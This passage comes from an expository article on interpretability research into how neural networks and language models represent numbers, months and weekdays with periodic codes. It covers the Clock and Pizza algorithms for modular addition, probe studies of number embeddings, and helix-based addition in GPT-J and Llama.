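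Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness. If a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. On a clock, 5 + 11 gives 4 and 2 + 8 gives 10, but both pairs have the centre as their midpoint. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and get very low scores.

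Other frequencies can make up for this, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the embeddings down to a few circles. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%. The Pizza network's embeddings contained three more circles, at twice the frequencies of the first three. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together, so the extra circles work best for the pairs that the first three get wrong. With all six, the Pizza network also reached 100%.

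The difference in scores provides a way to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues called their measure distance irrelevance. Take the score that the network gives to the right answer for every pair, and group the pairs by the difference a − b. Then calculate

distance irrelevance = average standard deviation within a group / standard deviation over all pairs

In a Pizza network the difference largely determines the score, so the scores within each group are similar and the ratio is low. In a Clock network the difference has little effect, and the ratio is closer to 1. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. A second measure compares how sensitive the output is to small changes in each embedding. The Pizza algorithm adds the embeddings, so it should respond to both in the same way. The similarity was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock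 network.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks between these two extremes by blending fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before the switch occurred. Some networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

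Goodness of fit is a poor way to separate the two algorithms. Sager and colleagues generated artificial scores from each formula and fitted them with waves of the other kind. In both directions the wrong formula explained 81% of the variance. This follows from the extra factor in the Pizza score. Averaged over all differences, |cos| is 2/π and its square is 1/2, so the two sets of scores share a fraction

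(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

Zhong and colleagues had found the same problem in a real network. After they reduced the Pizza network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, so someone who tried only that formula might have accepted it.

Sager and colleagues therefore measured how much more variance a fit explains when the Pizza formula is added to the Clock formula. The share explained rose by 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores but by at most 0.0012 for their trained networks, where distance irrelevance was at least 0.97. These networks had no attention, so fixing or removing attention doesn't always lead to the Pizza algorithm.

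The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the scores of networks trained by the standard method. Yet when Sager and colleagues used the fitted formula by itself, it gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The remaining variation differed a good deal between networks trained from different random starts, which suggests that little of it comes from a second algorithm common to them all.

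### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The 2025 paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, we can add 11 and 8 modulo 15 by working modulo 3 and modulo 5. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. The sum also leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5, and 4 is the only one of those numbers that does.

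Mathematicians call such lists cosets. A prime like 113 has no smaller factors, so it has no useful cosets, but a network can use something similar, which the paper calls an approximate coset. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so c − 16, c − 8, c, c + 8 and c + 16 sit close together, and a neuron tuned to that frequency responds to them similarly. At frequency 35, the neighbours of c are c − 42 and c + 42 instead. Each set contains many wrong answers, but the sets share few of them, so combining a few frequencies singles out the right answer.

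The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If a network adds cosines at m random frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Six frequencies are therefore enough for a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum when n = 113, and 13 are enough when n is one million. In networks trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, in the Clock, Pizza and attention-free designs.

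This explains why Clock and Pizza networks can have such similar spectra, but it leaves out how they combine a with b, which is where they differ. With only one circle, the Pizza network fails when a and b are nearly opposite each other on it, while the Clock network does not. Whether the two count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is meant to be.

Described at this level, the algorithm doesn't depend on the transformer design either. A recurrent network could use it to add a long list of numbers by keeping the running total as an angle on each circle and turning it by the right amount for each new number.

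### How training picks the frequencies

When p is prime, no frequency is better suited to the task than any other. If we relabel the numbers by multiplying each one by 14, modulo 113, every correct sum stays correct, since 14a + 14b = 14(a + b), but a wave of frequency 1 becomes a wave of frequency 14. Riemenschneider and Frank counted 12,656 relabellings that leave modular addition unchanged, including those that also shift the numbers. The use of frequencies 14 or 35 rather than others must therefore come from the random starting weights, the choice of training pairs or the training process.

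He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this with p = 23 in a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. After training, each neuron's input weights formed a cosine wave over the numbers, and its output weights formed another wave with the same frequency and twice the phase.

The doubled phase makes sense if each neuron squares its input, which is the case that He and colleagues mainly used for their theory. The neuron adds the two input waves and squares the result:

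[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² = [1 + cos(w(a − b))] × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

Squaring has produced a wave in a + b, and its phase is 2φ. Multiplying by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) then gives a term in cos(w(a + b − c)), where φ has cancelled out, along with others that still depend on φ. The phases of the neurons at each frequency turned out to be spread evenly round the circle, so the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. The average score per neuron is

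cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is nearly the Pizza formula, with a square in place of the absolute value. If the network uses every frequency equally, the scores also have false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. These are half as high as the true peak, so the network still gives the right answer.

Each trained neuron ends up with a single frequency, although its random starting weights contain a mixture of all of them. He et al. proved, for a simplified version of training, that the frequencies compete within each neuron. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current strength and on how close its output phase is to twice its input phase. A frequency that starts stronger and better aligned grows faster, which widens its lead until it dominates the neuron. They compare this to a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

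This explains why a neuron has one frequency, but not why a whole network has only a few. Different neurons end up with different frequencies, and together the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies available for p = 23. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found the same in networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding. Adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number of frequencies.

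Sager and colleagues rescaled the training signal to be the same size for every neuron in the first hidden layer. The resulting networks still fitted the Fourier algorithm, but they relied on more frequencies. Keeping only the six strongest frequencies gave an accuracy of 69%, compared with 86% after ordinary training.

Even a single neuron doesn't always settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. The neuron starts active for only one of the p² input pairs, and its output weights count against the right answer for that pair. Training therefore reduces the neuron's activity to zero. The neuron then has no effect on the output, so its weights stop changing. They end up with one value for a single number and another value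 for all the others. This pattern has equal power at every frequency, so for p = 113 no frequency has more than 1.8% of the total.

Small changes to the starting weights lead to the same kind of result, so this kind of result has a positive probability under random initialization. That probability must be tiny for large p, since almost no random start leaves a neuron active for exactly one pair. Memana's paper also describes a neuron that stays active and memorizes one sum.

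The counterexample shows that gradient descent on modular addition doesn't always produce single-frequency neurons. It is still unknown whether it always does so with activation functions that never reach exactly zero. The counterexample doesn't contradict the results for larger networks, because a single neuron can't solve the task and this one was trained without weight decay.

### Beyond addition

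Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after the other. The order matters here, unlike in addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a version of the Fourier algorithm that works for any finite group.

It replaces angles with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element a of a group by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

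trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are two-dimensional rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is again the Clock score. Each frequency corresponds to a different set of matrices.

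Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on the rearrangements of five objects. The scores from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in its output, and keeping only this part of the output reduced the loss by 70%. Different training runs often learned different sets of matrices, much as different networks learn different frequencies in modular addition.

It is less certain whether the networks multiply matrices. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, later researchers analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead.

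## Periodic codes for numbers and months, and their origin in text statistics

Sines and cosines are useful to a network trained on modular addition because the task wraps around. A language model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, but it also develops periodic patterns. The Fourier spectrum of its embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999 has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and its vectors for the months and the days of the week lie on circles in calendar order.

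Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first reported the circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They searched two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Representing a circle this way takes many dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, so they grouped similar vectors and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group put the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a score for features that don't split into simpler parts. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

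The circle of years needs a different explanation, since 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900.

### A spike does not mean that the groups separate

People's preference for round numbers probably explains the spikes that Fu and colleagues found by simply counting numbers in the training text. A model with the same spikes may have learned only this preference, unless a linear probe can also read a number's remainder from its embedding.

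Their theorem explains why the spectrum can't show whether a probe will succeed. Sort the numbers into T groups by their remainder on division by T (for T = 10, by their last digit). Let Φ be the total power at period T and its harmonics, with the transform scaled by 1/√N. Then

Φ = N × average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average

The second factor is the trace of the between-class scatter matrix, so the power depends only on the group averages, not on the scatter within each group. (One remark in the paper mistakenly divides by N, but the lemma and its proof multiply by N, as here.)

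One half of the theorem is that power is necessary. If a linear probe separates the groups perfectly, their averages must differ, so Φ can't be zero. The paper also makes the stronger claim that without power no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit gives the embeddings zero weight when all the group averages are equal. But other linear rules can still beat chance. For example, the groups {−1, −1, 2} and {1, 1, −2} both average zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six points correctly.

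The other half is that power is not sufficient, and here the proof uses a simple embedding with one dimension. Write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder, and let

e(n) = Ar + Bm

For T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. A sets the distance between the group averages, and B spreads out the numbers within each group. Take the numbers 0 to 999 with A = 1:

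- If B = 0.001, 347 sits at 7.034, and all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.099. The ten groups are far apart and a probe can easily tell them apart.
- If B = 1, 347 sits at 41, in exactly the same place as 338 and 329. The 1,000 numbers share only 109 positions, and no two numbers at one position have the same last digit. Even the best possible classifier can get only 109 right, or 10.9%, when guessing gets 10%.

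Φ is 8,250 in both cases. In the second case, the power at period 10 is still about 100 times that at the neighbouring frequencies, so the plot would show a large spike.

In the general proof, B is larger than (T − 1)A, so the remainders repeat in the order 0, 1, …, T − 1 along the line. A linear probe can cut a line into at most T intervals, so its accuracy is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N. With enough numbers, this bound is arbitrarily close to chance, and we can still choose A to give any amount of power.

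Real embeddings have about a thousand dimensions or more, so the direction in which the group averages differ also matters. A probe can tell the groups apart more easily when their averages differ along directions in which the embeddings otherwise vary little. The spectrum adds up the power over all dimensions, so it doesn't show whether they do.

### The same text, different networks

To see which networks learn separable groups, Fu and colleagues trained several of a few hundred million parameters each on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Gated DeltaNet, one of them, is a recent recurrent design. The probe scores run from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect:

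| | Remainder mod 2 | Remainder mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Raw counts, no network | chance | chance |

A score of 85 for ten groups means the probe classifies about 87% of the numbers correctly. The LSTM had a larger spike than the transformer, but its ratio of between-group to within-group variance along the best direction was about 100 times smaller. Its spectrum also closely resembled that of the raw counts. The LSTM's embeddings may therefore reflect little about numbers except how common each one is.

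Gated DeltaNet is also recurrent, so recurrence doesn't explain the LSTM's weaker results. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, the LSTM's scores rose substantially, to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 had made no difference. The residual connections also made the scatter within the groups much less lopsided, but that mostly describes the improvement, and it isn't clear why they help.

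The training algorithm also affects the mod 10 score. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72 but raised that of Mamba-2, another recurrent design, from 77 to 80. The spectra hardly changed. Two classical kinds of word embedding scored 27 and 29.

### Altering the text

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer fixed and changed what it could learn from the text. In some runs they limited its input to a short stretch of tokens at a time, or to only a few numbers. In others they changed the numbers themselves.

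| Change | Score for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens in view | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens in view | 51.7 |
| 1 number in view | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens in view | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The random draws in the last row kept each number as common as before but removed every link between a number and the text around it, and the spikes still appeared. So how often each number appears is enough to produce the spikes, but the separable groups come from context.

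Several kinds of context contribute. With only one number in view, the transformer can learn only from the words around it, and it still scores 45. Swapping the numbers keeps realistic runs of numbers but separates them from their text, and the score falls to 28.8. This suggests that the surrounding words matter more than the neighbouring numbers. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because swapping also fills the text with misleading numbers, while limiting what is in view only hides information.

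This is stronger evidence about origins than comparing finished models could give, because only the training data changed. It also shows that the spikes and the separable groups have different causes, although both grew smoothly and together during ordinary training.

In eight larger pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the scores for mod 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. Scores for mod 7 were at or near chance in seven of the eight, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84. Decimal notation doesn't make numbers that are seven apart look alike, so DeepSeek-V3 must have learned some other regularity.

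### Tokens and number bases

Models can also learn separable groups from arithmetic alone, but this depends on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, cut into tokens of three digits each. Each token of the answer is then

(token of a + token of b + carry) mod 1000

The models have to do modular addition to get any of these tokens right. They also use the same matrix to read tokens and to score possible answers, so the task shapes the number embeddings directly. The models showed clear spikes and nearly perfect probe scores for mod 2, 5 and 10, all of which divide 1,000.

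When every number and every sum fit in a single token, the task involved no wraparound. The spectra varied with the training algorithm and the random initialization, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. Likewise, for sums of six-digit numbers, the periodic code appeared when the tokenizer split the numbers into three-digit groups but not when most of them were single tokens.

The choice of base matters too. Training on six-digit sums in base 15 gave perfect probes for mod 3, 5 and 15, instead of the mod 2, 5 and 10 seen in base 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which addition modulo 10 or 15 can be split into smaller problems but addition modulo 16 can't. The explanation is plausible, but they tested only three bases, and only 16 is a power of a prime, so bases 9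 and 25 would be a good further test.

### Why the months form a circle

For the months, Karkada and colleagues have a theory that predicts the shape from the text. It applies to word embeddings. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j how common each word is. The embeddings capture the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

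An entry M_ij is positive if words i and j appear together more often than they would by chance. The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that for words such as the months, M_ij depends only on the interval between them. January and February, for example, should be linked about as strongly as July and August.

The matrix for the months is then circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves. If n words are evenly spaced round a cycle, with positions x running from −1 to 1, the proposition states that the embedding of word i, written in its principal components, is

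√(2/n) × [√λ₁ cos(πxᵢ), √λ₁ sin(πxᵢ), √λ₂ cos(2πxᵢ), √λ₂ sin(2πxᵢ), …]

The λs are the Fourier transform of the function that relates M to the interval. The proposition assumes enough dimensions to hold the whole matrix and, in its simplest form, no negative eigenvalues.

In Wikipedia, the link between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. For a large number of words, this gives the wave with m cycles per year an amplitude proportional to

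√[2σ / (1 + σ²π²m²)]

where σ measures how slowly the link fades. Suppose it fades by a factor of e every three months, which makes σ = 0.5. The second wave is then 56% as large as the first, and the third is 39% as large. The first wave draws the circle. The second bends it into a saddle, which researchers have nicknamed the "Pringle".

Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The predictions were good for the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not for their absolute sizes, because the actual matrix has many negative eigenvalues.

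These waves also have the signature of phantom oscillations, and the mathematics is the same. But months do form a cycle in the text, with December next to January, so the curve closes. Years don't form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, with waves that don't complete a whole number of cycles. This probably explains the "circle" of twentieth-century years in GPT-2.

Where the text statistics break the symmetry, the embeddings are distorted too. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles cover. The word "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

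### A circle without month pairs

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, removing those pairs should destroy it. To test this, Karkada and colleagues edited the matrix, setting P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, although they changed the matrix rather than the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

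The months still lay on a circle in the right order (with "May" excluded when computing the principal components), and the similarities between their embeddings were close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August", so the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. The embeddings have only 1,000 dimensions, too few to reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, so they keep the strongest patterns in the whole matrix, including the seasons. In the theory, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries.

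A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from just the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the order disappeared.

This is good evidence for word embeddings. It is less direct evidence for language models, because Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with an already trained model. They didn't retrain one on altered text the way Fu and colleagues did for numbers.

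### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. It considers sets of words whose co-occurrence stays the same under a group of transformations, such as shifts along the calendar for the months. The embeddings of these words are built from entries of the group's irreducible representations, the simplest matrices that can stand for its elements. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed also uses these representations, but their networks were trained to compute the group's operation, while here the symmetry is already in the data.

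How well the theory works depends on how symmetric the data are. In a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia, the average for each interval explained 87% of the variation in the matrix for the months. The leading four components matched the predicted waves with a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months.

Storan and colleagues also tested the theory on music, counting how often the 24 major and minor chords appear close together in 371 Bach chorales. Moving all the chords up or down by the same amount, or turning them upside down so that major becomes minor, should leave these counts roughly unchanged. This symmetry explained 82% of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor chords, and the embeddings matched them with a similarity of 0.98.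 The strongest pair of circles is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show which keys are closely related.

The third case is the night sky, where earlier researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found them in the expected order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the simplest harmonics, which make up the sphere itself, matched the true positions with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

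This sphere's origin in text statistics is less certain. Storan and colleagues couldn't measure how often the stars appear together in the model's training data, so they used the similarities between its activations instead. This shows that the model's geometry has the symmetry, but not where the symmetry came from. To connect the symmetry to text, they made embeddings from four astronomy books and got a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had picked these books from a set of 24 because co-occurrence in them already followed the angles. At the 5% threshold they used, about one book in 24 would pass by chance. Their simulations suggest that the weaker match is about what such a small collection of text should give.

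### Does a model turn the circle?

The circle of months therefore reflects a real regularity of language. It doesn't show that a model adds months by turning the circle, or even that it can add them. Engels and colleagues gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is":

| | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
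| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the starting day to a different day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the circle holds most of the information the models use to identify the starting day. This is strong evidence that the models use the circle, but the result would be the same whether they then rotated around the circle or did the sum some other way.

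Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but giving the hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

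They then moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model for the time of a train. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. When they instead moved the activation equally far in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", the prediction changed by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but off the circle.

Moving steadily round the circle in an early layer also changed the model's output in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between. In nearly 33,000 snippets of web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues had removed the shifts that context gave to all seven days alike. They conclude that the weekdays are seven distinct states that happen to be arranged in a circle. They studied only weekdays, which are already discrete, and colours might behave differently.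 Their findings also don't rule out rotation, since the network that adds modulo 113 also has only 113 separate points on each of its circles.

The circle's location is better evidence against rotation. Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition, looked for circles at each layer. They found one throughout the model at the token that names the starting month or day. But the model combines the starting point with the number to be added at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18. If it did this by rotating a circle, there should be one at that token too. Their probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25, after the model had worked out the sum.

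## Do pretrained language models add with periodic number codes?

Llama-3.1-8B adds using number codes with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even when the question is about months. The reason for using periodic codes is less obvious here than in modular addition, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. A model could instead place the numbers along a line and add their lengths. There is also good evidence of periodic codes in other models that add, but it is harder to establish what the models do with them.

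### Filtering waves out of the answer

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an older 48-layer model. They trained it further on sums of two numbers, each up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. The model's output weights turn the final residual stream into a score for every possible answer. The researchers applied these weights to each layer's contribution separately to see which answers' scores it raised, then took a Fourier transform of the scores across the candidate answers from 0 to 520.

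Some contributions favoured all the numbers near the right answer, which produces slow waves. Others favoured numbers at regular intervals, with spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The researchers then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10.4, and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Filtered layers | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
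|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit this pattern. Without slow waves from the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves from attention, it was off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly does modular addition. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful. When the high-frequency components have already been removed from attention, removing them from the MLPs too cuts accuracy from 78% to 27%, so the MLPs evidently contribute remainders as well. The filter also acts on a layer's output, which doesn't show where the model computed that output. An attention layer might copy a remainder that an earlier MLP had computed.

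The periodic code came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the sums from scratch, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no spikes, and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it used a pretrained model's number embeddings, kept fixed during training. This shows that the embeddings help, but not that their periodic part is responsible, because pretrained embeddings also group numbers by size. Removing only the periodic part from the fixed embeddings would be a better test.

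### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the number code and an algorithm that uses it. They studied three models that had no extra training on arithmetic, mainly GPT-J, which has 28 layers and got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right. Their formula for the activation at the token for a number a is

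h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The bracket contains nine functions, one linear and eight periodic, and the matrix C gives each of them a direction in the activations. One of the periodic functions, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number a, so it contributes nothing. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalized helix.

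They chose periods of 2, 5 and 10 because GPT-J's spectrum has spikes there. The spike at 2 appears in a transform over 360 numbers but not over 361, which they list as a limitation. Spectral leakage explains the difference, since a wave of period 2 completes 180.5 cycles in 361 samples. The evidence for a period of 100 is weaker, because a wave of that period completes only one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99, and any smooth code would contain such a wave. They included it partly because people write numbers in base 10.

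To test whether the model uses the helix, they used activation patching. Suppose the model reads 36 + 59, and we save its activation at the token 36. We then run it on 12 + 59, replace the activation at 12 with the saved one, and measure how much the score for 95 rises. Next we repeat this with the activation that the formula predicts for 36. If the formula leaves out something the model needs, the score should rise less. The largest increases at any layer of GPT-J were:

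| Inserted activation | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The real one | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine functions | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial, a control that is smooth but not periodic, did badly. A helix fitted to numbers in random order also had no useful effect, while one fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the periodic code when it adds. For some other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activation must also contain other information about the number.

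### What happens between the inputs and the sum

GPT-J produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum, again with nine functions, described that token's activation well. At some layers, patching in the helix fit worked better than patching in 27 principal components. The comparison slightly favors the helix, because it is fitted using the sum, whereas PCA selects directions by their variance. The average activation for each sum would be a stricter baseline, because it also uses the sum but doesn't assume a shape.

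If the model adds by adding angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition, 36 + 59 works like this:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

If we score each candidate answer by summing four cosines, one for each period, as the modular networks do, the right answer scores 4. 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81. So when a slightly noisy version of this code gives a wrong answer, it should usually be off by exactly 10. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern, since 46% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high.

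A periodic code may still be useful for addition, because numbers on a line are so close together that small errors can change the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, and the fit was excellent (R² of 0.997). But when they tried to add along this line, for sums up to 100, the result was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right over 80% of the time.

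They proposed that the layers of GPT-J divide the work as follows:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports much of this. Only 20 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the MLPs' effect. The earlier of these 11 MLPs affected the answer mostly through later layers, while the later ones affected it more directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark also approximated the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations kept about 75% of the performance.

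Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities to build the new helix, but they inferred this central step and couldn't isolate the computation. A model could also produce the same helix with the Pizza algorithm or by looking up remainders. For Llama-3.1-8B, the helix described the last token's activation less well.

Feucht and colleagues studied this step in Llama and found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that write to the directions containing the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other MLP neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period.

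Unlike GPT-J's MLP neurons, each of Llama's multiplies two different weighted sums of its input, so it could multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, as the angle-addition identities require. In the calendar questions, each factor responded to a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In plain addition, however, both factors responded to both numbers, so it isn't clear that even Llama's neurons follow the identities.

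Two interventions test whether the circles control the answer. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from a month question into an addition problem, Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, a natural mistake for a code whose longest period is 100. Moving the activation around the circles also changed the answer, but only when they made the circles ten times larger. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study by the company that employs some of the researchers, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of this enlargement.

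### A collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described some of the same models without using circles. They found that about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of Llama3-8B were enough for most of its arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to patterns a person can recognize, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. The researchers called these patterns heuristics and sorted 91% of the important neurons into types based on number ranges, remainders and digits.

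For 36 + 59, some neurons might boost answers between 90 and 100, others odd answers, and others multiples of 5. The only number that meets all three conditions is 95.

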